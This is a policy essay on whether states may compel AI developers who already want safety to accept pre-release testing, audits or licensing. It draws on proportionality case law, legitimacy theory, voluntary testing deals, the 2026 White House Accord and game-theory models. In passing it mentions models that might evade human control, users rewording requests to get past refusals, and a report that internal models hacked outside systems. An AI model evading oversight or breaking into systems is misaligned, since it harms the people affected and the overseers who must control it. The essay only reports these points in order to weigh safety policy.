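# Compulsory pre-release controls on AI developers who already share the aim of safety

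## What a shared aim settles and what it leaves open

Pre-release controls on artificial intelligence are requirements a developer must meet before people outside the company can use its model. They include publishing a risk document, testing, review by an outside body, and a regulator's approval. The debate over these controls is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and the frontier developers that train them. A developer releases (or deploys) a model when it makes the model available to outsiders, whether through a chatbot, through an interface that other firms' software can call, or by putting the model online for anyone to copy. Use by the developer's own staff is internal use, which can begin before release, in which case a check at release comes too late for it.

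Governments considering compulsory pre-release controls and the companies that would be subject to them both say they want AI to be safe. This shared aim can make compulsion seem to need little further justification.

1. Everyone involved wants AI to be safe.
2. Pre-release controls make AI safer.
3. So the state may force developers to accept pre-release controls.

AI developers may want safety, and pre-release controls may improve it, but it does not follow that the controls should be compulsory. Similarly, every parent in a town may want healthy children, and a run before breakfast may well make children healthier, but this does not give the council the power to make them run. The case for compulsion depends on what burdens it would impose, whether something gentler would work as well, and who has the standing to impose it. The premises are also too vague to settle the question, since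 "safe" specifies no level of risk and "controls" could mean anything from publishing a web page to vetoing a release.

### Four questions about a coercive measure

Constitutional courts meet arguments of this shape all the time, and judges have a procedure for finding what such an argument leaves out. Stone Sweet and Mathews (2008), in *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism*, follow this procedure, the proportionality test, from its German origins to Canada, South Africa, Israel and the European Union. (The United States is a partial exception, though American judges ask some of the same questions under the name of strict scrutiny.) A judge turns to the test once someone has shown that a government measure cuts into a right. The British version goes back to a Canadian judgment of 1986, *R v Oakes*, as the UK Human Rights Blog explains in *An ABC on proportionality* (2013).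 In plain words, the judge asks about:

1. Aim: is the objective important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. Suitability: is there a rational connection between the measure and the objective?
3. Necessity: could a less intrusive measure have done the job without giving up too much of the objective?
4. Balance: is the gain worth the burden on the people whose rights the measure limits?

A measure that fails on suitability or necessity is disproportionate at once, and no amount of importance in the aim can rescue it.

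A shared aim settles only whether the aim is important enough to justify the controls, and an aim can be important enough even if the person under orders disagrees with it. In 2009 the British Treasury ordered everyone in the country's financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, to hinder Iran's nuclear weapons programme. The UK Supreme Court, in *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), set the order aside, by five votes to four on the question of proportionality. The majority accepted the purpose but objected that the Treasury had singled out one bank for a risk that comes with banking generally, and that comparable banks posed just as much of it. The four dissenters thought the Treasury deserved more room for judgement. A regulator who stopped one developer's model while rivals went on selling equally capable ones would face the same objection.

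A dispute over pharmacies shows the whole test applied to people who shared the aim. In the 1950s a Bavarian statute allowed a new pharmacy only if the public needed it to supply medicines, and only if it could support itself without ruining neighbouring pharmacies. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) reviewed the statute in its *Apotheken-decision* (1958). The aim was a reliable supply of medicines, which a trained pharmacist who wants to open a shop has no reason to dispute. The judges doubted that the restriction was suitable. They found it hard to see what direct harm one more competent pharmacist could do to the public, and they suspected that limits of this kind protect existing businesses from competition, a motive that could never justify the restriction.

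To assess necessity, the judges ranked restrictions in three levels. The lowest covers rules on how people carry on a trade, the second covers requirements that applicants can meet by their own effort, such as training, and the highest covers conditions they cannot influence, such as local demand. The legislator must start at the lowest level and may move up only after showing a high probability that the lower level cannot deal with the danger. When assessing balance, the judges would accept a condition from the highest level only against severe dangers to a paramount public interest, and those dangers had to be provable or highly probable. The court struck down the limit on new pharmacies. According to its headnotes, which the German law-student site Juraexamen.info reproduces, only the freedom to open a pharmacy without conditions beyond the applicant's control was compatible with the constitution.

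Half a century later, the European Court of Justice accepted the same aim as grounds for compulsion. *Judgment of the Court* (2009) considered rules under which only pharmacists may run a pharmacy. The milder options were rules to protect the professional independence of employed pharmacists, or compulsory insurance. The court accepted that a state may fear that owners will ignore or evade the independence rules, and that insurance would not stop an owner from pressuring staff. So the two pharmacy cases differ on necessity, and in particular on how much proof a state must give that a milder measure would fail. European judges haven't settled on one standard. Mondaq's *German Federal Court of Justice Sets the Bar* describes a ruling against German price rules for medicines, in which the judges wanted statistics or other empirical evidence and found no adequate proof that the rules were suitable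 or necessary. The standard of proof matters greatly for AI, because many of the dangers that controls are supposed to prevent have not happened yet.

A compulsory safety test is hard to place on the German ladder. It resembles a training requirement in that it is the same for every applicant, known in advance, and something the applicant can work to meet. The BVerfG reviews such conditions fairly leniently. But if a rule demanded proof that a model has no dangerous capability at all, and nobody could supply that proof, effort would no longer help the applicant, and the strict standard for the top rung would seem the right one to apply.

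Why bother with balance, once a measure has turned out to be necessary? Two German scholars gave reasons while the doctrine was taking shape, and Stone Sweet and Mathews recount them. Rupprecht Krauss pointed out in 1953 that, with necessity as the only limit, a negligible public interest could excuse a severe intrusion. Peter Lerche added in 1961 that any measure at all can pass as necessary if the government describes its purpose widely enough. (Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, goes further: Barak (2012), in *Proportionality stricto sensu (balancing)*, calls balance the most important of the tests.)

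Lerche's point applies directly to the argument from a shared aim, because "safe AI" is a very broad purpose. If it means no risk at all, only a permanent ban on release will achieve it, which rules out every milder control. If it means keeping a model from helping an amateur make a biological weapon, milder controls may be enough and can be compared. Anyone who argues from the shared aim has to specify the danger, and how much of it is tolerable, before the question of necessity has a definite answer.

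### The case for controls as its authors put it in 2023

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, made an early and detailed attempt to supply what the bare inference lacks. The list of authors includes staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so part of the argument for government intervention came from inside the industry. (A note on the first page warns that authorship implies neither agreement with every claim nor the backing of anyone's employer.)

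"Frontier AI Regulation" defines a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities severe enough to threaten public safety, such as letting a non-expert design and make a biological or chemical weapon, or evading human control. Developers train foundation models on broad data and can adapt them to many tasks. The definition uses "could" because some precautions have to start before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. For a first rough marker, the paper suggests around 10²⁶ operations of training computation, which was perhaps more than any model had used by then.

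They rest the case on three problems. The first is that capabilities appear unexpectedly. A model's overall performance improves fairly smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills can improve suddenly, and users keep finding new ones after release by prompting the model differently, connecting it to tools or training it further. The second is that developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but determined users find wordings that get past the refusal. The third is proliferation. Training a frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, while running a finished one costs vastly less, so anyone who obtains a copy has most of what the developer paid for. Meta offered its language model LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week it was on several public websites.

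These problems make a decent argument that pre-release controls are suitable. If a company cannot recall a model that others have copied, a check before release at least comes in time. Yet the same authors also give a reason for doubt. They concede that nobody can test for everything a general-purpose model might do, and that gradual release to groups of users has been a main way of learning a model's limits. They quote Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, as saying that some of what a model can do comes to light only after a million people have used it. So a developer can oppose a long wait before release because it cares about safety, and the shared aim can't settle that disagreement about means.

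Anderljung and colleagues say little about whether compulsion is necessary. They write that self-regulation is "unlikely to provide sufficient protection" and that government will have to step in. This was a reasonable judgement of likelihood in 2023, but it is the premise that someone who trusts the developers' good intentions would deny. The shared aim makes necessity harder to show, because the more sincerely developers want what the state wants, the more plausible it is that advice or a voluntary arrangement would be enough.

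They take more care to weigh the drawbacks of regulation. Rules that come too early could lock in a poor understanding of the technology. Heavy rules could burden safety research itself, and a regulator without enough expert staff could end up depending on the companies it supervises. They also warn that regulation can entrench existing firms, as the German judges suspected with pharmacies. They think licences suit only the highest-risk activities, where the evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate.

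### From publication to licensing

Whether a pre-release control is necessary depends on how it compares with other measures, and these controls vary widely in strictness. The mildest require developers to publish safety documents, as California's 2025 frontier transparency law does. A company complies with a rule that only requires publication even if its document is frank and alarming, so the pressure on the company comes from readers.

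Compulsory testing without a power to block goes a step further. The developer must test its model or let someone else test it, but may release it whatever the result. The SAFE AI Act, proposed by Senator Mark Warner, roughly fits this category. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, lead a process to test and verify models, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's survey of pending measures, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

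A power to block gives officials legal authority to stop, delay or reverse a release. The FRONTIER Act, a June 2026 House bill, would combine independent audits with emergency orders by the Secretary of Commerce against activity that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". These orders could cover internal use as well as release.

Under licensing, nobody may release a frontier model until a regulator approves it. Anderljung and colleagues compare this to medicines, which companies may sell only after proper testing. They also consider licences for development, since thieves can steal a model before its release and staff may already be using it. Of the measures Crowell & Moring list, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is closest to licensing but goes further. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the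 public.

Replacing an emergency power to block releases with licensing changes what happens when officials can't decide. Under the emergency power, a model is released unless they block it, while under licensing it is held back until they approve it. Much of the evidence about frontier models is uncertain, so indecision would probably be common, and this default could matter more than the wording of the safety standard.

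As of December 2026, no US federal statute requires a developer to pass a safety test or get permission before releasing a frontier model, and the federal bills above are still proposals. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) relay a report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that one of the FRONTIER Act's authors is reworking the bill and may go ahead without her Republican co-author.

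### Worth having, and entitled to command

Suppose that one of these controls passes all four questions. Someone still has to give the order, and the merits of the control don't settle who may. The philosopher A. John Simmons drew the relevant distinction for whole states. Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, takes justification to mean showing that an institution is morally acceptable and better than the alternatives to having it. Legitimacy, in his sense, is a right that the institution holds against particular people: to impose duties on them, to have them obey, and to use force if they don't. (Stone Sweet and Mathews use "legitimacy" for the question about the aim, which is a different thing.)

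Simmons compares a state to a business. A firm doesn't gain a right to have you as a customer, or to bill you for services you never asked for, by being efficient, generous and useful. That right has to come from some actual dealing between you and the firm. Simmons, following John Locke, thinks the same is true between a state and each of its subjects, where in Locke's account the dealing is consent.

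Sharing the aim of safety is an attitude, and Simmons argues that attitudes cannot make an authority legitimate. If they could, a government could strengthen its right to rule by indoctrinating people. Having a good reason to consent is also different from consenting. A company that declares its commitment to safe AI has not thereby agreed to take orders from a safety agency, or even said whether there should be one.

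Immanuel Kant's followers would dispute the separation between justifying a state and establishing its authority over particular people. On Kant's view, people's rights are secure only under a common system of law, so each person has a duty to enter such a system and accept the obligations it imposes. The argument that justifies the state therefore also gives it authority over everyone in its territory. Simmons objects that Kant never quite explains why someone who respects other people's rights but declines to join injures members who are already secure, or why a duty to live under *some* state becomes a duty to obey a particular one. Sleat (2015), in *Justice and Legitimacy in Contemporary Liberal Thought*, likewise objects that many liberal philosophers now treat a state's right to rule as nothing more than its being sufficiently just. This old dispute remains unresolved. If the Kantians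 are right, the argument for compulsion doesn't need a separate premise to establish the state's authority over developers.

Even on Simmons's own terms, though, the distinction gives a reluctant developer less protection than it seems to. He allows that people can owe a just state compliance because they benefit substantially from it or deal with it in other meaningful ways. A company that relies on its country's courts, contracts and patents has many such dealings, and would struggle to explain why an AI statute alone lacks authority over it. The distinction protects the developer more against a body it has no dealings with, such as an industry association it never joined.

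The business example is also about people who merely stay away. In Locke's theory, everyone has a duty not to harm others, with or without a state, and a company that releases a dangerous model to the public is doing more than staying away. Simmons's argument therefore rules out inferring a duty to obey a regulator from its usefulness, but such a duty could still rest on the claims of the people whom a release endangers.

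### How far the aim is shared

The discussion so far rests on the first premise, that everyone wants safe AI, and developers may well be sincere about this. But two sincere companies can still disagree about how much risk is acceptable, who should measure it, and how long a release should be delayed to reduce it. Anderljung and colleagues propose that the results of a risk assessment should determine whether and how a developer deploys its model. Every safety-minded company could agree to that principle because it doesn't specify how much risk is too much.

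Developers who share the aim of safety can still disagree about when a model is safe enough to release. Suppose a finished model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster if released today, and each month of further testing and repair halves that chance. A company that accepts a risk of 1 in 2,000 waits one month, while a company that insists on 1 in 16,000 waits four. The waits also depend on whose estimate of the starting risk the companies believe. If an independent evaluator puts it at 1 in 250 and both companies accept that figure, they have to wait three and six months to meet the same standards. If they trust only their own staff's estimates, the waits stay at one and four months.

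Developers who agree on the risk can still disagree about how much a delay costs. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion and the first month of extra work lowers its probability by 1 in 2,000, that month prevents $500 million in expected harm. Suppose the second month prevents $250 million, the third $125 million and the fourth about $62 million. A company that values each month of delay as a $200 million loss will stop after the second month, while one that values it as a $50 million loss will continue through the fourth. The loss can include harm to patients who wait longer for a treatment the model would have helped to find, as well as lost profit. A regulator with power over the release would have to choose among these dates, and almost any choice would overrule a company that wanted the model to be safe.

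## The view that a shared aim makes compulsion unnecessary

If developers already want safe models, threatening them with penalties may not help much. When an outside evaluator thinks a model is riskier than the company's own staff do, the evaluator's test results might show who is right, but a fine can't. A company that cares about safety has good reason to read those results and delay the release. On this view, developers mostly lack information and common standards, and a government can help with both without compulsion.

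On this view, compulsion fails the necessity part of the proportionality test because a milder measure, a voluntary standard, would work just as well. People who hold the view often add that a voluntary standard would work better because it can be updated faster. An agency that wants to change a binding rule usually has to draft the change, consult on it and sometimes defend it in court, while companies and testers can change a voluntary standard at their next meeting. Developers release new models every few months, so a test that was demanding in spring may be far too easy by autumn.

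Compulsion may also make developers less candid. A company that shows its model to an official who can punish it may be giving that official evidence against itself, so its lawyers will probably tell it to provide only what the statute lists. An official without that power has a better chance of seeing the embarrassing results. In May 2026 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, which contrasts the US government as a potential "collaborator" with the European Union as an "adversary", because the EU's AI Act relies on compliance duties and penalties. Castro mentions that European officials have complained of being excluded from some testing of frontier models. Their exclusion fits the argument about candour, though American companies could have other reasons to show a model to their own government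 first.

Some evidence suggests that developers act on bad news without being ordered to. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations' systems. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, both companies paused training on their new models and largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. But they were reacting to harm that had already happened, and pre-release controls are meant to act before harm occurs.

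Governments have also moved toward this view. MeriTalk reports that the declaration from the 2026 AI summit in New Delhi stresses "industry-led voluntary measures". The first summit's declaration, in 2023, by contrast, focused heavily on safety and equitable access.

### Testing by agreement

The American body Castro has in mind is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* traces these agreements to earlier ones made with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, which CAISI has since renegotiated to suit the Trump administration's priorities.

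Developers may give CAISI models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. This helps because a tester who only gets refusals learns little about what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards. The tests cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* (2026), from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the group running them brings in staff from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. A single developer would struggle to assemble that expertise, some of which is presumably secret, so the government has information to offer.

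*Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) reports that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. CAISI's earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies later patched. This is good evidence for the cooperative view, since the companies had agreed to the testing.

Patching a flaw often takes little effort, however, and the company would want to fix it anyway. It would be harder to act on a finding that nobody can patch and that calls for months of delay. The administration has not disclosed the details of the agreements, or what it expects a developer to do after a bad result. Carvao supports early testing but wants Congress to define which models and risks the testing covers, set deadlines for reviews and protect the testing from political interference, partly so that it survives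 a change of president. The next administration could close the programme even if companies were willing to take part.

### The case against pre-approval

Castro was responding to a proposal for licensing, also called approval regulation, which goes well beyond testing. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, had said the administration was studying an order requiring advanced AI systems to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are.

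Castro accepts that frontier models raise real cybersecurity concerns, but he objects first to the delay that required approval would cause. Developers often release new models within months, while the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. He argues that waiting for permission would also make firms less willing to experiment, and that the decisions would become political. The Department of War had recently been in a dispute with Anthropic, and Castro asks readers to imagine that dispute if the government could also have held up all the company's commercial releases. Developers in that position would put effort into pleasing officials that could have gone into their models.

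Castro thinks the public would get little safety in return. Other countries will keep building frontier models, and Americans will be able to download the ones published openly, so a determined attacker could get similar capabilities elsewhere. Attackers can also exploit critical systems without advanced AI, because those systems run on insecure code and outdated equipment. He would rather repair them, give CAISI more money and develop safeguards for specific risks. He also rejects the comparison with drugs because he thinks AI models are more like software, publishing or speech, for which American law generally punishes fraud or defamation afterwards and doesn't require approval in advance.

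The aircraft comparison is a weak argument against testing itself. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, whom Carvao quotes, has called for reviews that take "a few days or a few weeks". If CAISI can test a model quickly when the developer volunteers it, a legal duty to submit the model shouldn't make the same tests slower. The extra time, and most of the political danger, would come from waiting for official approval. Castro's argument is fairly strong against approval regulation, but it mostly doesn't apply to compulsory testing without a power to block release, apart from his worry about turning a collaborator into an adversary.

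Castro's claim about safety depends on how far foreign models lag behind American ones. If they are several months behind, holding back an American model gives defenders that long to prepare. Anthropic gave defenders time to prepare for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software. It first shared the model with 50 organisations, which used it to find and patch flaws in their own software. Castro could fairly reply that Anthropic did this voluntarily.

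### The White House Accord

The most prominent voluntary promise of 2026 is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI of any kind.) Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the six executives who signed: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. The one-page text describes four layers of control that each company should have:

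1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that keep models from breaking into computer systems unintentionally.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure problems get fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal team and the outside evaluator.

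Supporters defended the Accord by pointing to the companies' willingness. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, who said that the firms were "accepting responsibility" and that this was far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never come. Trump said the companies would be "policing each other". Asked why the rules weren't tougher, he said the AI chiefs "love" America, according to Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. That answer relies on good motives alone and leaves out the information and common standards that make the cooperative view plausible.

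The Accord has no force of law, so nobody can enforce it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin holds it to the standard of the federal committee that screens foreign investment, which he once helped run. By law, that committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The Accord's signatories wrote only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. They used the word "will" once, when they promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

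Even a court that could enforce the text would struggle to find a breach. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor or single method of testing. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky's complaint that nobody has defined "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or proposed a way to measure them. The companies also appear free to choose their own evaluators and decide whether to publish the results, according to 444's *Trump átnevezte a mesterséges intelligenciát, de továbbra sem szabályozza rendesen* (2026), a Hungarian report that draws on the Guardian.

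Supporters of the cooperative view can still defend starting with pledges this loose. Developers have no agreed way to measure alignment, and companies facing penalties would have bargained for wording they could hardly break. The one firm promise, to meet and write standards, is also what these supporters recommend, and the signatories acknowledged that turning the steps into law may later make sense. But Ben Buchanan, who helped write similar pledges for the Biden administration in 2023, told Sanger that officials recognised even then that pledges alone would not be enough.

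### A model of promises with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) offers a more formal argument for voluntary promises. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning the most.

Two companies race to develop a dominant AI product. Each company either always takes safety precautions, which cost 1 unit per round, or always skips them. The product takes 100 rounds to develop with precautions, and skipping them makes a company 1.5 times as fast. In each round, the companies share an income of 4 units in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a prize of 10,000 units, which they split if they finish together. A company that skips precautions risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

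With these numbers, the race has three ranges of risk. If the chance of disaster is below about 33%, both companies do better by skipping precautions. Above about 78%, precautions win out without any outside help. In between, both companies would be better off if both were careful, but carelessness spreads because a careless company beats a careful one to the prize. (At a 50% risk, the paper's formulas give two careful companies about 51 units each per round and two careless ones about 39, while a careless company facing a careful one averages 76.)

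Han and colleagues then let the companies make promises before the race. A commitment to take precautions holds only if both companies agree to it, and making one can carry a small cost. Each company follows one of five strategies:

| Strategy (the paper's code) | Offers to promise? | Takes precautions? | Punishes a broken promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punisher (PS) | Yes | Only if the rival promises too | Yes |
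| Quiet partner (AS-in) | Yes | Only if the rival promises too | No |
| Cheat (AU-in) | Yes | Never | No |
| Careful outsider (AS-out) | No | Always | No |
| Open risk-taker (AU-out) | No | Never | No |

Punishment slows the cheat, from a speed of 1.5 to 0.5 in the main example. It also slows the punisher, by 0.3 in one case and by 1 in another. A loss of 1 would bring a careful company to a halt. In a second version, an outside institution such as the European Union or the United Nations punishes cheats, so the companies don't have to. A company that takes risks openly escapes punishment in both versions because it never promised anything.

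The paper simulates 100 companies that imitate successful rivals and occasionally try something else, and calculates how much of the time each strategy prevails. Open risk-takers dominate when the risk is low, punishers in the lower part of the middle range, and careful outsiders at higher risks. So companies mostly take precautions in the races where precautions leave them better off as a group, and skip them in the others.

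In the model, punishing every careless company, whether or not it made a promise, gives worse results. If punishment is cheap and effective, it suppresses risk-taking even where the risk is low and companies benefit from taking it, a problem termed over-regulation. If punishment is expensive, a lot of carelessness remains in the middle range. Promises reduce both problems, and the regulator doesn't have to know how risky a particular race is. This is attractive for a new technology, whose risks may only become clear after many people have adopted it.

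The promises work partly because a punisher also skips precautions when its rival refuses to promise, so refusing brings no head start. Among real developers, this would mean that signatories abandon their safety measures whenever an important competitor stays out, which is undesirable in a safety agreement. However, the reported levels of safety are similar in a variant where players take precautions whether or not a commitment forms.

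The model also leaves out the public. In it, a disaster costs the careless company its earnings and hurts nobody else, so "social welfare" means the companies' welfare, and a 30% chance of disaster can count as acceptable innovation. If disasters also harmed outsiders, precautions would be worth taking at much lower risks, but the companies' incentives would stay the same. Open risk-takers would still dominate races in which they did serious damage, and nobody would punish them.

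### Whether punishment brings compulsion back

Han and colleagues call the commitments voluntary, but their effectiveness depends in large part on penalties. When peer punishment is inefficient, cheats can survive in the population. Halving the institution's penalty worsens the results in the middle range. Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a cheat's reputation could serve as punishment, and that legal contracts could make companies keep their promises.

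A contract still involves compulsion, but it begins later than under a mandatory rule. A company can refuse to promise, but once it has promised, a court can enforce the promise. Similarly, nobody has to sign a lease, but a tenant who does can't simply stop paying rent. A contract also avoids much of the difficulty Simmons raised about legitimacy, because a signed promise is an actual dealing between the company and whoever receives it.

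The model therefore gives some support to the claim that the state need not compel companies to join a safety agreement. It gives much less support to the claim that an agreement can work without penalties, and the Accord has none. To bring the Accord closer to the model, the signatories would have to replace "should" with "will", define their terms and accept a penalty for breach. Competitors who wanted to punish each other might also need permission. Martin notes that Amodei has asked the government to waive antitrust restrictions so that developers can work together on safety.

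Even a sincere company that expects to keep its promise could reasonably worry about such a penalty, because the terms might be vague, the findings mistaken or the administration hostile. Castro's point about politics applies to enforcement as well as to approval. These worries are reasons for careful drafting and a right of appeal, but they don't show that goodwill is enough. The Center for American Progress reports that Anthropic itself has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" across the industry.

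### Companies that stay out

The Accord binds only those who sign it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting in September but did not sign. A company that stays out may still care about safety, and Microsoft had agreed to CAISI's testing in May. But a developer that cared little about safety would have the most to gain from staying out while its rivals took precautions.

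Defenders of voluntary arrangements can reply that customers, insurers and employees will put pressure on such a developer. A large customer can refuse to buy from a company that hasn't passed certain tests, but only if those tests have been agreed on first. OpenAI's blueprint for federal AI policy includes a "procurement gate", which would presumably make safety requirements a condition of selling to the government. But the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that the gate and the blueprint's other main requirements have prerequisites that OpenAI leaves unstated.

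Customers may also want fewer restrictions. In March 2026 Anthropic tried to limit military use of its model Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the White House rejected the limits and banned the model from military use. The government, as a customer, penalised a developer for being too cautious. Castro also expects that officials might use contracts to constrain developers without a formal licensing regime, and worries about the resulting uncertainty. A company that depends on government business could find such contract terms hard to refuse.

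Insurers could charge a careless developer more, or decline to cover it. But a developer has reason to buy insurance only against losses it would otherwise have to bear. If a disaster would mostly harm outsiders who could never recover their losses from the company, the premium wouldn't reflect most of the danger. Insurance is therefore a weak substitute for law, because its pressure on developers depends on how much the law makes them pay.

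Employees have had a more visible effect. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit to air his concerns about AI, and his post on X set off a wave of public warnings. Amodei then published an essay calling for slower development until safeguards caught up, and for regulation requiring transparency and outside audits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and committed his company to having outside evaluators work inside it, while Musk posted that "Dario is right". The sequence suggests that pressure from inside one company can reach its rivals within days, though it doesn't prove that Coxon's resignation caused any of these responses. Such pressure depends on employees who are worried and can afford to leave, and a developer that cares little about safety may not hire many of them.

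## The view that developers who share the aim still need compulsion

A developer that cares about safety may still release a model too early if it expects its rivals to do the same. If it waited alone, it could lose customers, staff and investment, and it might not protect anyone, since a rival could release something just as dangerous a few weeks later. This is an assurance problem, in which each party would do its share if it were sure that the others would do theirs. On this view, a law with penalties gives sincere developers good reason to think that the others will wait too, which their own sincerity can't give them.

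### From Hobbes to Rawls

Thomas Hobbes described the problem in *Leviathan* (1651). Two people with no government over them agree to an exchange, and one of them has to deliver first. Hobbes thought that person takes a foolish risk, because "he that performeth first has no assurance the other will perform after". Without a common power over them, any reasonable suspicion makes the agreement void. Once such a power can force both to perform, the suspicion is no longer reasonable and the agreement binds them. So the threat of force helps even the person who always meant to deliver, because it makes delivering first safe.

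Hobbes blamed the suspicion largely on ambition, greed and anger, which might suggest that better people would not need the threat. John Rawls, in section 42 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), distinguished two problems, using terms from the economist Amartya Sen. In an isolation problem, each person does best by not contributing, whatever the others do, and everyone ends up worse off than if all had contributed. In an assurance problem, people are willing to contribute only if they expect the others to.

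Rawls thought that assurance problems persist even among citizens who know they share a sense of justice. They may still suspect that some people aren't doing their part, and the suspicion tempts them to stop doing theirs. Public penalties remove the grounds for suspicion, though in a well-ordered society the state might hardly ever have to impose them.

### Two developers and a fine

A simple game shows how much doubt is enough to break an agreement. Two developers each choose either to be careful, which means finishing their safety work before release, or to go fast. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for a developer, counting both its profits and its concern for safety.

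| | Rival is careful | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 4 | 0 |
| Company goes fast | 3 | 2 |

Both companies most want both to be careful. A company that is certain its rival will be careful will be careful too, since care is then worth 4 and speed only 3. But if the rival is careful with probability *p*, care is worth 4*p* on average, while speed is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Care is the better choice only if *p* is at least 2/3. A company that thinks its rival is 60% likely to be careful will therefore go fast, even though it would much prefer that both were careful.

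A two-thirds chance that a rival will be careful is hard to reach, because the rival is making the same calculation. Suppose a company thinks its rival is 80% likely to be sincere about safety and 80% likely to trust the company in return. If the rival is careful only when both are true, and the two are independent, the chance is 64%, which is too low. The threshold is harder to reach with more companies. With four rivals, each independently 90% likely to be careful, the chance that all four are careful is about 66%, which is slightly too low if a single fast rival is enough to spoil the outcome.

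Now add a fine of 1 for going fast. Speed is worth 1 + *p*, and care becomes the better choice once *p* reaches 1/3. With a fine above 2, care is best whatever the rival does, and since both companies are careful, neither ever pays. (What matters is the expected fine. If the regulator catches only one fast company in five, the fine has to be above 10 to have the same effect.)

A company could do without a fine if something else raised its confidence above two-thirds, such as published test results or an outside evaluator working inside the rival's offices. The cooperative view could therefore be right about developers who already trust each other a good deal. The case for penalties is stronger when trust is low or hard to build quickly.

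The game changes if going fast against a careful rival is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the first company to release can win most of the market. The expected value of speed is then 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* expected from care for any possible *p*. Even a company that is certain its rival will be careful does better by going fast. This is a prisoner's dilemma, Rawls's isolation problem, and the companies' interests conflict. They would share the aim of safety in the sense that both prefer 4 each to 2 each, but trust alone won't lead them both to be careful.

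A fine of 1.5 turns the conflict back into an assurance problem, in which care is best if the rival is careful with probability at least 1/2. A fine above 2 makes care best in every case, as it did before. A regulator that sets the fine high enough doesn't have to know which game the companies are playing. This is an advantage over information and promises without penalties, which work only if the companies trust each other enough and aren't strongly tempted to be careless.

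Both companies should also welcome the fine, since it moves each from 2 to 4. In "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), about herders who overgraze a shared pasture, the biologist Garrett Hardin recommended this sort of arrangement, which he called "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". His example was taxes, which people grumble about but accept as compulsory because voluntary ones would favour people without a conscience. So a company that asks for a law against something it is still doing needn't be a hypocrite. But Hardin wanted agreement from a majority of the people affected, and an AI release affects far more people than the handful of companies in the race.

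### Which game developers are playing

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the AI companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma because any lab that slows down alone risks commercial and technological defeat. That risk exists in both versions of the game, since a careful company facing a fast one gets 0 in each. The versions differ in whether a company would still go fast if it were sure that its rivals were careful, and nobody has been in a position to find out.

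In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives produce a race to the bottom, but doubts that the industry can be trusted to police itself. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues more bluntly that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest can't be aligned, and that he wasn't worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. That would put Anthropic in the version with the 5. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because a company can sell shares and still be careful about releases.

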